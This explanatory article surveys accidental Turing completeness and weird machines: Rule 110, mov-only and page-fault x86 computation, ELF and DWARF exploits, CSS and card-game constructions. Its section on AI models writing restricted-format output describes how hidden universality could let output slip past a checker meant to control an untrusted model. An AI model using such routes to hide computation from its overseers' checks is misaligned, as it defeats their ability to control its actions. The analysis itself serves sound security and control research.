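# Accidental Turing completeness and weird machines in restricted formats

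## What restricted formats promise and how the promise fails

A restricted format is a data format or language that its designers deliberately limited in what it can express, usually so that a program can check a file before anyone uses it. Examples include stylesheets, fonts, image files, packet filters and many configuration languages. The limit amounts to a promise about behavior. For example, a font should only describe the shapes of letters, and a filter should always finish. The promise turned out to be false for a surprising number of formats, because someone found a way to make the format, or the software around it, carry out any computation. This is usually called accidental Turing completeness. Security researchers use the term "weird machine" for an unintended computer that someone can program with crafted input.

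### Formats, grammars and interpreters

Every format has a grammar that determines which files are well formed, and an interpreter, the program or hardware that reads a file and acts on it. For example, the interpreter for stylesheets is a browser, and the one for machine code is a processor.

In formal language theory, a string is a finite sequence of symbols and a language is any set of strings, so the language of a format is the set of all its valid files. A recognizer is a program that decides whether an input belongs to that set. In 1956 Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by expressive power, and each higher rank requires a more powerful recognizer.

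| Grammar class | Example of a language | Machine that recognizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Dates in the form 2011-11-25 | Finite-state machine, with a fixed number of states and no other memory |
| Context-free | Brackets nested to any depth | Pushdown automaton, which adds a stack |
| Context-sensitive | Some number of a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | Linear-bounded automaton, with working space in proportion to the input |
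| Unrestricted | Descriptions of programs that eventually halt | Turing machine, which may run forever on strings outside the language |

A format's place on this ladder determines what a checker (any component that accepts or rejects a file before use) can decide. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treats input handling as language recognition. According to Dartmouth's synopsis of LangSec, a recognizer too weak for its language will meet inputs that push it into unexpected states. According to the same synopsis, whether two recognizers accept exactly the same inputs is a solvable problem for finite-state machines and deterministic pushdown automata, but unsolvable in general for more powerful machines.

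The complexity of a format's grammar measures how hard it is to recognize a valid file, not what an interpreter can compute from that file. A grammar that accepts every string of 0s and 1s is about as simple as a grammar gets, yet those strings can still be programs for a Turing-complete interpreter. A strict syntax check therefore doesn't limit computation by itself.

### Why designers give up power

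A Turing machine is a finite table of rules plus a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given its description as input. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given unlimited memory and time. No physical computer has unlimited memory, so in practice people call a language Turing-complete if its only limit is the size of the hardware.

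Alan Turing found in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program in a Turing-complete language and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. *Recursive Functions* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program H could decide it. A second program, G, could then take the text of any program X and use H to find out whether X halts when given its own text as input. G stops if H outputs "no" and loops forever if H outputs "yes". When G runs on its own text, H's output is about G itself. G then halts if H outputs that it won't, and loops forever if H outputs that it will halt. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

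Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could decide such a property, and let A be a program that has it. Assume that a program which never produces output lacks it (if not, the roles are swapped). To learn whether some program X halts, we could write a new program that runs X, discards the result, and then behaves like A. The new program has the property exactly when X halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

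Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. A checker can still work if it rejects whatever it cannot show to be safe, though it will also reject some harmless programs. Bytecode verifiers, which examine low-level code before it runs, work this way. Designers can instead restrict the language. In a total language, every program finishes. A straight-line program has no loops and can compute only functions of bounded size. The online catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists some of what such restrictions make possible: proofs that programs terminate, bounds on the resources they use, proofs that two implementations of a protocol are equivalent, and safe rewriting of a program into a faster one.

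In 2006 the W3C, the body that sets web standards, issued the Rule of Least Power, which advises choosing the least powerful language suitable for the purpose. Mendelsohn, one of the editors, argued that the features that make languages powerful can complicate or prevent analysis. The line between restricted and Turing-complete languages was already blurred. A W3C draft (2005) listed PDF as close to Turing-complete and SQL and XSLT as in fact Turing-complete, although users tend not to treat them that way.

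### One step needs no loop

Leaving loops out of a language often doesn't stop it from being Turing complete. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1936 shows why.

Kleene's starting point is the class of primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that one can build from very simple ones by composition and by loops that have a set number of passes before they start, so they always finish. To reach everything computable one must add unbounded search, written μ: try 0, 1, 2 and so on until some condition holds, with no guarantee that it ever will. The normal form theorem states that a single search is enough. For every computable function f there is a number e, in effect the program's code, such that

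f(n) = u(μs T(e, n, s))

Here s is a number that encodes a complete record of a computation, T checks whether s is a correct record of program e halting on input n, and u extracts the answer from the record. T and u are primitive recursive and are the same for every f. Computing any f therefore requires only one unbounded search, for an s that passes the check.

Lecture slides from the University of Colorado restate the theorem in terms of a machine's steps. Let config(n) be the complete state of a machine after n steps. Then config(n+1) = succ(config(n)), where succ carries out one step, and the only unbounded part of the computation is the search for the first n at which the machine has reached its final state. For a fixed universal machine, succ doesn't need a loop, because it only reads the symbol under the head, looks up the rule, writes a symbol and moves one place.

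So a loop-free language that can express this one step becomes universal when something outside the language applies the step repeatedly. The result of each pass must be available as input to the next, and the storage must be able to grow. If the storage has a fixed size, the system is strictly a finite-state machine, even if it has too many states for anyone to examine.

### Rule 110 by hand

The step can be far simpler than a Turing machine's. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change at the same moment. The new value of a cell depends on the cell itself and its two neighbors, according to eight entries:

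| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 01101110, is the number 110 in binary, hence the name. Take a row of eight cells and treat everything beyond its ends as 0:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
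| After one step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first step, cell 3 and its neighbors form the pattern 001, so cell 3 becomes 1. Cell 5 is in 101 and becomes 1, while cell 8 is in 100 and stays 0. In the second step, cells 4, 5 and 6 are each in 111, so all three become 0. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) states the rule in a form useful for checking such rows: a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbor is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbors are 1. As a formula, the new value is (cell or right) and not (left and cell and right), which any format with basic logic can express.

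Yet Rule 110 is universal, as Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985. Cook published the proof in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. It shows that Rule 110 can simulate a cyclic tag system, a very simple computer that holds a tape of Ys and Ns and a circular list of strings. At each step, the system removes the first symbol of the tape, appends the current string to the end if that symbol was a Y, and moves on to the next string. With the list YN, N and the tape Y, the tape becomes YN, then NN, then N, then empty. With longer lists, cyclic tag systems can imitate any Turing machine.

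Rule 110 simulates the tag system using gliders, small patterns that travel across a repeating background and change when they collide. The middle of the starting row encodes the tape, and a repeating pattern on the right encodes the list. A second repeating pattern, on the left, sends in gliders that convert arriving symbols into tape data. Cook's compiler turns any Turing machine into such a row, in which the fourteen bits 01101001101000 eventually appear if and only if the machine halts. No general method can therefore predict whether those bits will ever appear, even though each step is easy to compute. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that the simulation needs only polynomial time, whereas Cook's original construction took exponential time.

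*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) checked Cook's proof against a precise definition of local simulation and supplied details he had left open, including how to decode the result. A gap remains between the theorem and file formats because the proof needs patterns that repeat forever in both directions. According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether the rule is universal from a finite starting pattern. Such gaps contribute to disputes over what counts as a universality proof for a real format.

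Something must then repeat the step. A person can do this. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* includes PowerPoint animations that form a Turing machine as long as a user keeps clicking the only active trigger. A timer that redraws a screen can also repeat the step, as can a scheduler that reruns a job every minute and feeds it the file that the last run left behind. Some interpreters repeat the step themselves by re-evaluating a document until nothing in it changes. Sometimes a bound does hold. The image format JPEG XL can express Rule 110 in about 50 bytes, but according to the same catalogue, the format seems to cut images into squares of at most 1,024 pixels a side, which severely limits what any such automaton can compute.

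### How exploits became programs

Attackers reached a similar conclusion through practice. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) begins its history with the buffer overflow, in which a program copies input into an area of memory too small for it and overwrites the adjacent memory. That memory often holds the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends. A famous tutorial by the pseudonymous Aleph One explained how to point this address at machine code carried in the input. Many readers focused on the machine code and overlooked that the target program's own instructions did both the copying and the jump.

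In 1997 another pseudonymous researcher, Solar Designer, showed that an attacker could jump to routines already in the target's standard library instead of supplying machine code. Tim Newsham chained several such calls in 2000, and within months Gerardo Richarte described how to write almost any program this way. Other parts of the target could also serve as instructions. One widely used memory allocator stored the pointers for its list of free blocks between the blocks themselves, where an overflow could alter them. The allocator's routine housekeeping would then write a value the attacker chose to an address the attacker chose, which gave the attacker a working "move" instruction.

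According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term "weird machines" first appeared in a 2009 talk. The slides for a shorter version, given at the Chaos Computer Club's 2010 congress, include the question of what a system can "really compute". In 2011 Thomas Dullien, also known as Halvar Flake, described exploitation as "setting up, instantiating, and programming" a weird machine. Sassaman, Bratus and Patterson (2011) wrote that a weird machine arises when input recognition fails and internal code receives something it was not written for. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) built on this by proposing formal language theory as a basis for security design.

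By 2013 researchers had published weird machines built from the metadata in executable files and from a processor's handling of page faults. Dullien formally defined the term in 2017. The emphasis has since moved away from bugs. *Technical Perspective*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that advanced exploits mostly reuse a target's mechanisms as designed, and that the programmer's error is only one of many ways to get in.

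### Three routes to forbidden power

Bratus and colleagues note that the hidden mechanism may come from a system's design, its interaction with other programs, or its implementation. The same three sources apply to restricted formats, and each needs a different repair.

On the DATA route, the format as designed can already express a hidden computation. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* reports, for example, that the vector image format SVG allows a slow encoding of Rule 110. Correct software runs the computation, so the only fix is to change or limit the format, which may break files that people rely on.

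COMPOSITION means that limited parts can do more together than any of them can alone, so inspecting each part separately reveals nothing wrong. For example, the Unix tool find searches directories and mkdir creates them. The catalogue lists the pair as able to run Rule 110, up to a large width set in advance, because find can call mkdir on only the directories whose names match a pattern. A loop-free format combined with a user who clicks is another example.

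With a QUIRK, the interpreter departs from its specification, as the memory allocator did after an overflow. A patch fixes that flaw, but reading the specification doesn't help find the next one. Real attacks often combine the routes, starting with a bug and then using ordinary features for most of the computation.

### Computing something and affecting something

A program's expressiveness is what it can compute, and its authority is what it can affect, such as files, memory or the network. A universal computer inside an image with no outside access can run any computation, but it can affect only the image's pixels and how long they take to draw. A one-line command with no loop can delete a directory, even though a checker can analyze the command completely.

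The C function printf shows that even a weak language can grant authority. It fills a text template with values, and its template language does not look like a programming language. But one directive, %n, writes the number of characters printed so far to an address in memory. Bratus and colleagues recall that few people realized that if a program let outsiders choose the template, it also let them write to its memory.

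Computing power confers no new authority, so *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* goes too far, taken literally, when it describes hidden universality as an escape hatch to a system that could do anything. Its better argument is that computing power and authority reinforce each other. An attacker acting blindly will often fail, but inserting a program lets the attacker compute the right move during the attack. Expressiveness also prevents a checker from predicting how a program will use the authority it has.

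### When an AI model writes the file

The same considerations apply to a possible safeguard for AI models that people do not fully trust. The model may answer only in a restricted language, such as a filter language without loops instead of a scripting language, and a checker examines each answer before anything acts on it. This safeguard depends on the restriction holding. If the language is universal through DATA, Rice's theorem limits what the checker can decide, and its designers may not know this. If it is universal through COMPOSITION, the checker may approve a harmless piece of something larger. If it is universal through a QUIRK, the checker's analysis will be based on a specification that the interpreter does not follow.

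Computation hidden in a model's output can make the artifact's behavior depend on data the model has not seen, in ways the checker did not anticipate. The model gains less from this when it can do the computing beforehand. It is also uncertain whether a model would find such constructions, since people have often needed a long time. Langton's ant, an automaton with two rules, was not proved universal until 14 years after its invention, even though its inventor had suspected it was from the start. A designer who counts on a similar delay is making an assumption about the model that the format does not enforce.

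## Computing with one x86 instruction, and with none

Banning the instructions that make decisions, namely comparisons and conditional jumps, would do little to limit what machine code can compute. Two constructions for x86, the processor family in most PCs, show this. One uses only the copy instruction and a single jump, and the other computes without completing any instructions.

### Comparing two values by copying

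The x86 instruction mov copies a value from one place to another. It can put a constant into a register (one of the processor's few internal storage slots), load a register from memory, or store a register to memory. It cannot directly compare two values or jump. In *mov is Turing-complete* (2013), Stephen Dolan proved that mov can still simulate any Turing machine if one unconditional jump at the end of the program returns to the start.

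The trick is to use values as addresses. To test whether x and y are equal, the program writes 0 at address x, writes 1 at address y, and then reads address x back. Domas (2015), in *The M/o/Vfuscator*, illustrates this with small numbers:

| Instruction | x = 3, y = 3 | x = 2, y = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Write 0 at address x | Address 3 holds 0 | Address 2 holds 0 |
| Write 1 at address y | Address 3 holds 1 | Address 3 holds 1 |
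| Read address x | 1, so x and y are equal | 0, so they differ |

The program can use the answer to choose between two values. It writes one value at some address N and the other at N+1, then reads from N plus the answer. An answer of 0 gives the first value and an answer of 1 the second. The mov instruction can do this addition while working out the address. Dolan only adds 0 or 1 to an even address, which amounts to setting its last bit.

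### One pass of the simulated machine

Dolan gives each tape symbol its own memory address, so the equality test works on symbols. Each state of the Turing machine is a linked list of transitions. Each transition has four entries: the symbol that triggers it, the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state's list. The tape consists of the current cell and two stacks, one for the cells to its left and one for the cells to its right, with the nearest cell on top. To move right, the program pushes the current cell onto the left stack and pops a new one from the right stack.

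Each pass through the program tries out one transition. Without branches, the same instructions run whether or not the transition applies, so they must cancel out when it doesn't. Suppose the transition is "on b, write x and move right", and the tape holds a, then the current cell, then c:

| Step | Current cell holds b | Current cell holds d |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the trigger b | 1 | 0 |
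| Write the selected symbol | x | d, as before |
| Push the cell onto the left stack | Left stack is x, a | Left stack is d, a |
| Pop from the selected stack | Right stack, so c is now current | Left stack, so d is current again |
| Select the next transition to try | First one of the next state | Next one of the same state |

If there are no transitions left to try, the Turing machine has halted. The program then selects address 0 and reads from it. This address is invalid, so the program crashes, which serves as its halt instruction. Otherwise, the jump starts the next pass.

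Dolan points out that the jump is essential, because a finite sequence of mov instructions always finishes. On a real x86 processor, mov can write new machine code into memory for the processor to run next, which would make the result trivial. Dolan considers this cheating, so the proof uses no self-modifying code.

The proof also applies to most simpler processors, since they have the same loads and stores under other names. Four registers are enough, because a program can keep the contents of any others in a ring of memory cells.

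### From the proof to a C compiler

Domas turned the proof into a practical tool. The first version compiled Brainfuck, a toy language with eight commands. The second, documented in *M/o/Vfuscator2*, compiles ordinary C programs into mov instructions, and its test script compiles an implementation of the encryption standard AES this way.

The compiler handles "if X equals Y, set X to 100" by keeping a dummy copy of X. The result of the comparison selects the address of either the real X or the dummy, and the program always writes 100 to that address. To jump, the program stores the target address and switches itself "off", after which instructions work on dummy data until the target is reached. Each instruction comes with a check of whether its own address is the target, and the program switches back "on" when they match. In Domas's example of a twelve-instruction loop, jumping back by five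 means running through six other instructions with no effect. The program does arithmetic with lookup tables, such as a list of 256 answers for adding 1 to a byte. The resulting programs are extremely slow, and the optional floating-point emulator alone takes about 500,000 instructions.

The compiler can also do without Dolan's jump. Domas registers the start of the program as the handler for illegal instructions and ends the program with an illegal mov, which sends the processor back to the start. Besides mov, a program that calls libraries built with a normal compiler still needs one jump to reach them and a floating-point instruction to collect certain results.

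Domas's later paper, *X86 is Turing-Complete without Data Fetches*, shows how to compute without ever reading data from memory. Each memory cell is a short piece of code that loads a constant into a register and jumps back to its caller. To change the cell, the program overwrites the constant inside that code. This relies on self-modifying code and ordinary branches, which Dolan's method of comparison and selection avoids. An operating system that never lets a program write to its own code would therefore block Domas's construction but not Dolan's.

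### What x86 does when a memory access fails

Bangert, Bratus and colleagues (2013) went further in *The Page-Fault Weird Machine*, building a computer from the way 32-bit x86 processors respond to errors. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses. The memory management unit (MMU) translates these into physical addresses using page tables, which divide memory into 4,096-byte pages. If the tables have no valid entry for an address, the processor raises a page fault and looks up how to handle it in another table. It also pushes a four-byte error code onto the handler's stack. Stacks on x86 grow downward, so this subtracts four from the stack pointer, the register that holds the address of the top of the stack.

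Starting the handler can also fail, for example because the stack has no room for the error code. The processor then raises a double fault, which has its own entry in the table of handlers. If another fault occurs while the processor is handling the double fault, the machine resets.

An entry in this table usually gives the address of a routine to run, but it can trigger a task switch instead. The processor then saves most of its registers to a record in memory and loads a new set from another. This helps the system recover from errors that may have corrupted the old registers. Operating systems rarely use the feature for everyday switching between programs, because hand-written routines are faster, but the hardware still supports it.

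Bangert and colleagues gave every handler an invalid address. When the processor tries to fetch a handler's first instruction, it causes another page fault, whose handler also has an invalid address, and so on. The processor never completes an instruction, but each fault makes it save registers, load registers and push an error code.

### Subtraction and branching from faults

Together, these side effects implement a single instruction, which Bangert and colleagues call movdbz. It has a source variable, a destination variable and two possible next instructions, A and B. If the source is 0, movdbz stores 0 in the destination and continues at B. Otherwise it stores the source minus 1 in the destination and continues at A.

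Each variable is a saved stack pointer, equal to four times the variable's value. When a fault loads this pointer and pushes the error code, the pointer drops by four, which decrements the variable. If the variable is already 0, the pointer can't go any lower, so the push fails and the processor raises a double fault instead of the page fault that would otherwise follow. The two kinds of fault lead to different tasks, which makes this a conditional branch.

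Bratus and Bangert (2013), in *Page Fault Liberation Army*, go through the process for a stack pointer of 4, which represents the value 1. In simplified form:

| Event | Stack pointer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A page fault loads the first task | 4 | The variable is 1 |
| The processor pushes the error code | 0 | The variable drops to 0 |
| The handler's address is invalid, so another page fault saves this task and loads the next | 0 | The next instruction starts with the value 0 |
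| The processor fails to push the error code | 0 | A double fault takes the branch to B |

The source and destination can be different variables because each task's record spans two pages. When the processor loads the task, the current page tables map the half with the stack pointer to the source. The processor then switches to the task's own page tables, which map the same half to the destination, so it later saves the result there.

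### The busy bit and the sixteen colors

The processor has a safeguard against tasks that loop forever. When it enters a task, it sets a "busy bit" in the task's descriptor, an entry in a system table, and it won't switch to a task that is already busy. But the bit is recorded only in this table, which is in ordinary memory. When the processor leaves a task, it saves registers to memory even if they haven't changed. Bangert and colleagues arranged the page tables so that two of the saved registers overwrite the descriptor with a copy that is identical except that the busy bit is 0. Each task switch therefore clears the bit that should have prevented the loop.

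The trick works for only 16 descriptors, those just before a page boundary, so the instructions of a longer program have to share them. The processor also can't switch from a task to itself, so two instructions that can run consecutively need different descriptors. Assigning the descriptors is therefore a graph-coloring problem with 16 colors, in which no instruction can have the same color as a possible successor. If no such coloring exists, the compiler inserts dummy instructions until one does, which at worst makes the program four times as long.

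Because a third fault causes a reset, a program also can't have two double faults in a row. After a branch, the compiler usually inserts an instruction that puts a large number into the variable that had reached 0.

### Running programs without instructions

The prototype sets aside one page for the stack. A page holds 1,024 four-byte values, so each variable is a 10-bit number between 0 and 1,023. In *Instruction-less computation*, the blogger kristerw (2015), who wrote a simpler implementation, explains that wider variables would be of little use because the time for an addition roughly doubles with every extra bit. The machine can only count down, so to add two numbers it must subtract both from the maximum and then subtract the result from the maximum. For 2 + 3, it counts down from 1,023 to 1,018, and then needs 1,018 more steps to get from 1,023 to 5.

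Even so, movdbz is enough for general computation. Bangert and colleagues used it to build a subtract-and-branch instruction that earlier work had proved Turing-complete. Erdi (2013), in *Yo dawg I heard you like esoteric programming languages*, instead compiled Brainfuck into movdbz. Bangert and colleagues estimated that a 32-bit machine could hold about a million instructions and as many variables if the compiler used memory efficiently, but their own compiler was limited to a few thousand instructions.

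For their demonstration, they ran Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, using 31 movdbz instructions per cell. After each generation, the processor returned to normal x86 code, which drew the grid on the screen. The construction works only in 32-bit mode. They noted that 64-bit chips can still switch to that mode, and believed that 64-bit fault handling has similar power, but didn't demonstrate it.

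None of the emulators and tracing tools that the researchers tried reproduced all the hardware behavior the machine needs. They attributed this to developers debugging such tools against popular operating systems instead of the hardware's specification. According to Bangert's project notes, *Computing with traps*, the emulator Bochs was an exception and ran the programs correctly, although other tricks could still tell it apart from a real processor. Another widely used emulator, QEMU, still had trouble in 2018, when a user reported that a system built on the same technique crashed in QEMU but worked in Bochs (qemu-devel, *0x8 exception encountered but not handled*). Running untrusted code in an emulator to check its behavior could therefore produce a crash where a real processor would continue computing.

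### Relatives in linkers and exception handlers

Similar machines exist in software that most programs depend on. On Linux, an executable file in the ELF format contains relocation entries, which the loader uses to fill in addresses before the program starts. In *"Weird Machines" in ELF* (2013), Shapiro, Bratus and Smith used three of the many types of entry to build instructions for moving, adding and conditional jumping. Moving and adding are close to what these entries normally do. For a jump, entries overwrite the loader's record of which table it is processing and where that table ends. They compiled most of Brainfuck into such entries, all of them well formed.

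Shapiro and colleagues also built a back door into the network tool ping that gave its user full administrator rights. It took nine relocation entries and one symbol entry, and left the program's code unchanged. It used only a fraction of the available computational power, and they warn against treating Turing completeness as a measure of practical danger.

The second related machine handles exceptions, the errors that a program throws and catches while it runs. To return to the code that catches an exception, the program must restore the registers of earlier function calls. Compilers such as gcc describe how to do this in DWARF, originally a debugging format. DWARF's designers deliberately included a small stack-based language with arithmetic, memory reads and conditional branches, which together provide all the ingredients of general computation. *Exploiting the hard-working DWARF* (Oakley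 and Bratus, 2011) uses this language, without needing a bug, to build a complete dynamic linker, which finds library functions in memory, in less than 200 bytes.

DWARF also shows how a language can differ from its interpreter. The standard sets no maximum stack size, but gcc's interpreter allowed only 64 words. Because DWARF programs also can't write directly to memory, this interpreter is strictly a finite-state machine within one run. The limit seems to have been arbitrary, and the linker stayed within it, using fewer than 20 words.

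In the terms used for restricted formats, DWARF is a case of DATA. The page-fault machine is a case of COMPOSITION, because its tables are well formed and use documented features that form a computer only when combined. The ELF machine has elements of both.

### What this means for a checker

Banning branch instructions does not bound computation. Dolan's program contains no conditional jump, and its only jump always goes to the same place. A stricter checker could reject all jumps, but Domas's illegal mov would still pass. According to Domas, one could also create the loop by mapping several pages to the same address or by letting execution wrap around the top of memory. A list of mov instructions is only sure to finish if nothing runs it again, and a checker can't establish that from the program alone because it depends on the surrounding exception handlers and page tables.

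Recording which instructions run doesn't reveal what a program computes either. Domas, in *A Crisis of Existential Import*, reduces any C program to the same short loop, which copies values between addresses taken from a list. The processor executes an identical sequence of instructions for AES encryption and for the game Minesweeper, and only the list differs. The page-fault machine completes no instructions, so there are none to record. Bangert and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to define trust in a system by the instruction traces it can produce, as security analyses commonly do.

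Such programs can still be analyzed. A trace that includes memory addresses would easily distinguish AES from Minesweeper. *Combating Control Flow Linearization* presents a method for undoing the kind of obfuscation that Domas's compiler produces, and finds that the obfuscation is far from perfect. But a checker needs to treat the data as part of the program, and many don't. Oakley and Bratus found that the antivirus program F-Prot recognized known malware in a file's code section but missed the same bytes in the exception-handling section. They regarded this as circumstantial evidence, since most antivirus software is closed-source.

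A checker may read different bytes from the ones that will run. The processor keeps separate caches of address translations for instructions and for data. Bangert and colleagues describe an earlier technique, Shadow Walker, that makes the two caches translate the same address differently. A virus scanner reading that address finds a harmless page, while the processor executes a different one.

The page-fault machine gives an attacker no new authority. Only code with full control of the processor's tables, normally the operating system's kernel, can set it up, and an attacker with that much control can already run ordinary instructions. Bangert and colleagues state that their machine is neither a vulnerability in the processor nor an exploit. Its main practical use is to hide a computation from people and tools that look for instructions. A system that accepts files from an untrusted generator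 can rule the machine out by never letting those files change the tables.

The objection is weaker for the other constructions. Any program can use mov, and whoever supplies an executable also supplies its relocation entries and exception tables. A checker has to cover the metadata as well as the code, and it needs limits on time and memory that hold no matter what the program computes.

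## Stylesheets, card games and spreadsheets, and what counts as proof

Dolan's proof for mov spells out how to simulate any Turing machine, so readers can check every step. Many other claims of accidental universality rest on a demonstration, such as a web page or a video of a game. One such page did not prove that CSS, the language of web stylesheets, is Turing-complete, though people cited it as proof for years. The argument over it raised most of the questions that anyone claiming universality has to answer.

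### Rule 110 in a grid of checkboxes

A CSS rule begins with a selector, which picks out elements of a web page, such as headings or buttons, and the rest of the rule changes their appearance. CSS long had no obvious way to repeat a calculation, and browser developers wanted to keep it that way. According to *Duty calls*, a post by a developer named Jonas, they rejected a selector that would pick an element based on what comes after it. Dave Hyatt, an engineer on the browser engine WebKit, explained that it would require several rendering passes and that they didn't want CSS to be Turing-complete.

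In early 2011 Eli Fox-Epstein, a computer science student, presented a page that ran Rule 110 using only CSS and HTML, the language that describes a page's content. The page has a ten-by-ten grid of invisible checkboxes, each with a colored label, and a checked box stands for 1. A CSS selector can refer to elements a set number of places earlier, so a CSS rule can color a label depending on the boxes 9, 10 and 11 places back. In a grid ten columns wide, these are the cell directly above and its two neighbors.

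The CSS rules only change what is visible, so a person has to check the new boxes by repeating a fixed series of keypresses. The person never has to decide which boxes to check, because the CSS hides every box that should stay unchecked and the Tab key skips hidden elements.

Jonas accepted the keypresses, since a mechanical device could produce them, but objected to the rules. The number of places to look back depends on the grid's width, so a grid with eleven columns needs different rules from one with ten. A Turing machine's rules stay the same no matter how long the input is, whereas any fixed set of CSS rules could only handle rows up to a certain width.

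Fox-Epstein and Jonas, in *CSS3 proven to be turing complete*, concede this and present a repaired version. It uses a link target to mark the next cell to update. CSS can recognize the target wherever it is, so the same rules work for any width. For unlimited memory, they imagine a server that sends more HTML whenever the page needs it. They point out that C isn't strictly Turing-complete either, because every implementation must fix the length of a memory address, which limits how much memory a program can use.

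### A clock made from animations

In *Expert CSS*, Ori (2023) replaced the keypresses with a mouse pointer that can stay still. The main obstacle was that a CSS variable can't depend on itself, even through a chain of other variables. If a stylesheet defines a count as its own value plus 1, the browser treats the definition as invalid.

Ori got around this by using two animations. An animation can set a variable, and while it is paused the browser keeps the last value instead of recomputing it. The first animation, "capture", copies the count into a second variable. The second, "hoist", copies that variable back to the start of the calculation. No circular definition exists at any moment as long as the two never run together:

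| Phase | Running animation | Captured value | Hoisted value | Count (hoisted value plus 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None yet | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Capture | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Hoist | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 again | Capture | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each phase has its own invisible element. When the pointer is over one, the next expands to cover the same area, so it is now under the pointer and its phase starts. Ori used this clock to run the Game of Life indefinitely on a 42-by-42 grid and to write the game Breakout. The stylesheet relies on :has(), a newer selector that styles an element based on what is inside it, much like the one browser developers had once turned down.

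Clement Cherlin's *css is turing complete* simulates a small Turing machine directly. The user only has to move the pointer to a marked spot within five seconds of opening the page.

### An 8086 processor in a stylesheet

In February 2026, Lyra Rebane's *x86CSS* removed the need for a mouse pointer as well. The page runs C programs that Rebane compiled into machine code for the Intel 8086, the ancestor of today's PC processors. Rebane wanted a demonstration that needed no input, because some people don't accept a clock that depends on a mouse. The page's script only makes the clock faster and more stable, and the programs also run with scripts turned off.

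Conffab's *Putting the C in CSS Crimes*, a transcript of a talk by Rebane, describes the design. The clock is an animation that repeatedly steps a variable from 0 to 3. Style queries, which apply rules only when a variable has a certain value, use this clock to switch other animations on and off. Three variables hold the state. The first is copied to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first with a calculation applied.

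CSS now also has an if() function for conditionals. Each memory cell is a separate variable. To read from an address, the stylesheet uses an if() with a case for every cell. To write, it sets one variable to the address and another to the new value, and every cell has a condition that checks whether the address is its own. Another variable holds the address of the next instruction. A comparison subtracts two numbers and records whether the result was zero or negative, and a conditional jump uses this record to choose the next address.

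Rebane implemented most of the 8086's instructions, adding them as the test programs needed them. The emulated processor has 1.5 kilobytes of memory by default and runs at about five cycles per second, a millionth of the original chip's speed.

A website that bans scripts but accepts stylesheets can therefore still run programs. Narrower bans can fail too. The social network Cohost let users style individual elements but not add style blocks, which they would have needed to define animations. According to Conffab, users borrowed an animation that the site had defined for its loading icon, and embedded SVG images that contained complete style blocks. Both workarounds are cases of COMPOSITION, because the users' own styles followed the rules.

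### A Turing machine made of cards

*Magic: The Gathering* is a two-player card game in which players build their decks from more than 20,000 different cards. In *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) embedded a known 2-state, 18-symbol universal Turing machine in the game.

Each creature represents one cell of the tape. It has a type, a color and two numbers for its strength and toughness, such as 3/3. The type represents the symbol in the cell, and the numbers represent the cell's distance from the machine's head, starting with 2/2 for the cell under the head. Green creatures are to the left of the head and white ones are to the right.

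Thirty-six cards encode the machine's rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each card creates a new creature when a creature of a certain type dies. Players adapt each card to its rule by using other cards that permanently change words in its text. For example, one edited card creates a white 2/2 Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies, which represents the rule "on symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left".

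In each step, the first player, Alice, casts spells in a fixed order. Suppose an Aetherborn is under the head, with an Elf to its left and a Faerie to its right:

| Event | Elf (green) | Cell under the head | Faerie (white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the step | 3/3 | Aetherborn, 2/2 | 3/3 |
| First spell takes 2 from every creature for one turn | 3/3 after recovering | The Aetherborn dies and a white 2/2 Sliver appears | 3/3 after recovering |
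| Second spell adds 2 to every white creature | 3/3 | Sliver, 4/4 | 5/5 |
| Third spell takes 1 from every creature | 2/2, so now under the head | Sliver, 3/3, so now to the right | 4/4 |

The construction represents the two states with two sets of rule cards, which alternate between active and inactive. A step normally lasts four of Alice's turns, so the same set is active when the next step begins. If a rule changes the state, the step lasts only three turns, so the other set is active instead.

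Special creatures mark the ends of the tape. When the head reaches one, the cards create a new marker one place farther out and the old position becomes blank, so the tape can grow without limit. If the machine halts, a blue creature appears, which completes the set of colors Alice needs to win with another spell. If it never halts, the game is a draw under the rule on endless loops.

### Taking away choices and putting them back

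Churchill's earlier machine, described on the website *Magic: the Gathering is Turing Complete*, needed four players and included cards with effects that a player "may" use. Declining one of these effects could stop or change the computation. The 2019 version needs two players and uses only compulsory effects. One card forces Alice to cast whatever she holds each turn, and another prevents her from paying for anything else.

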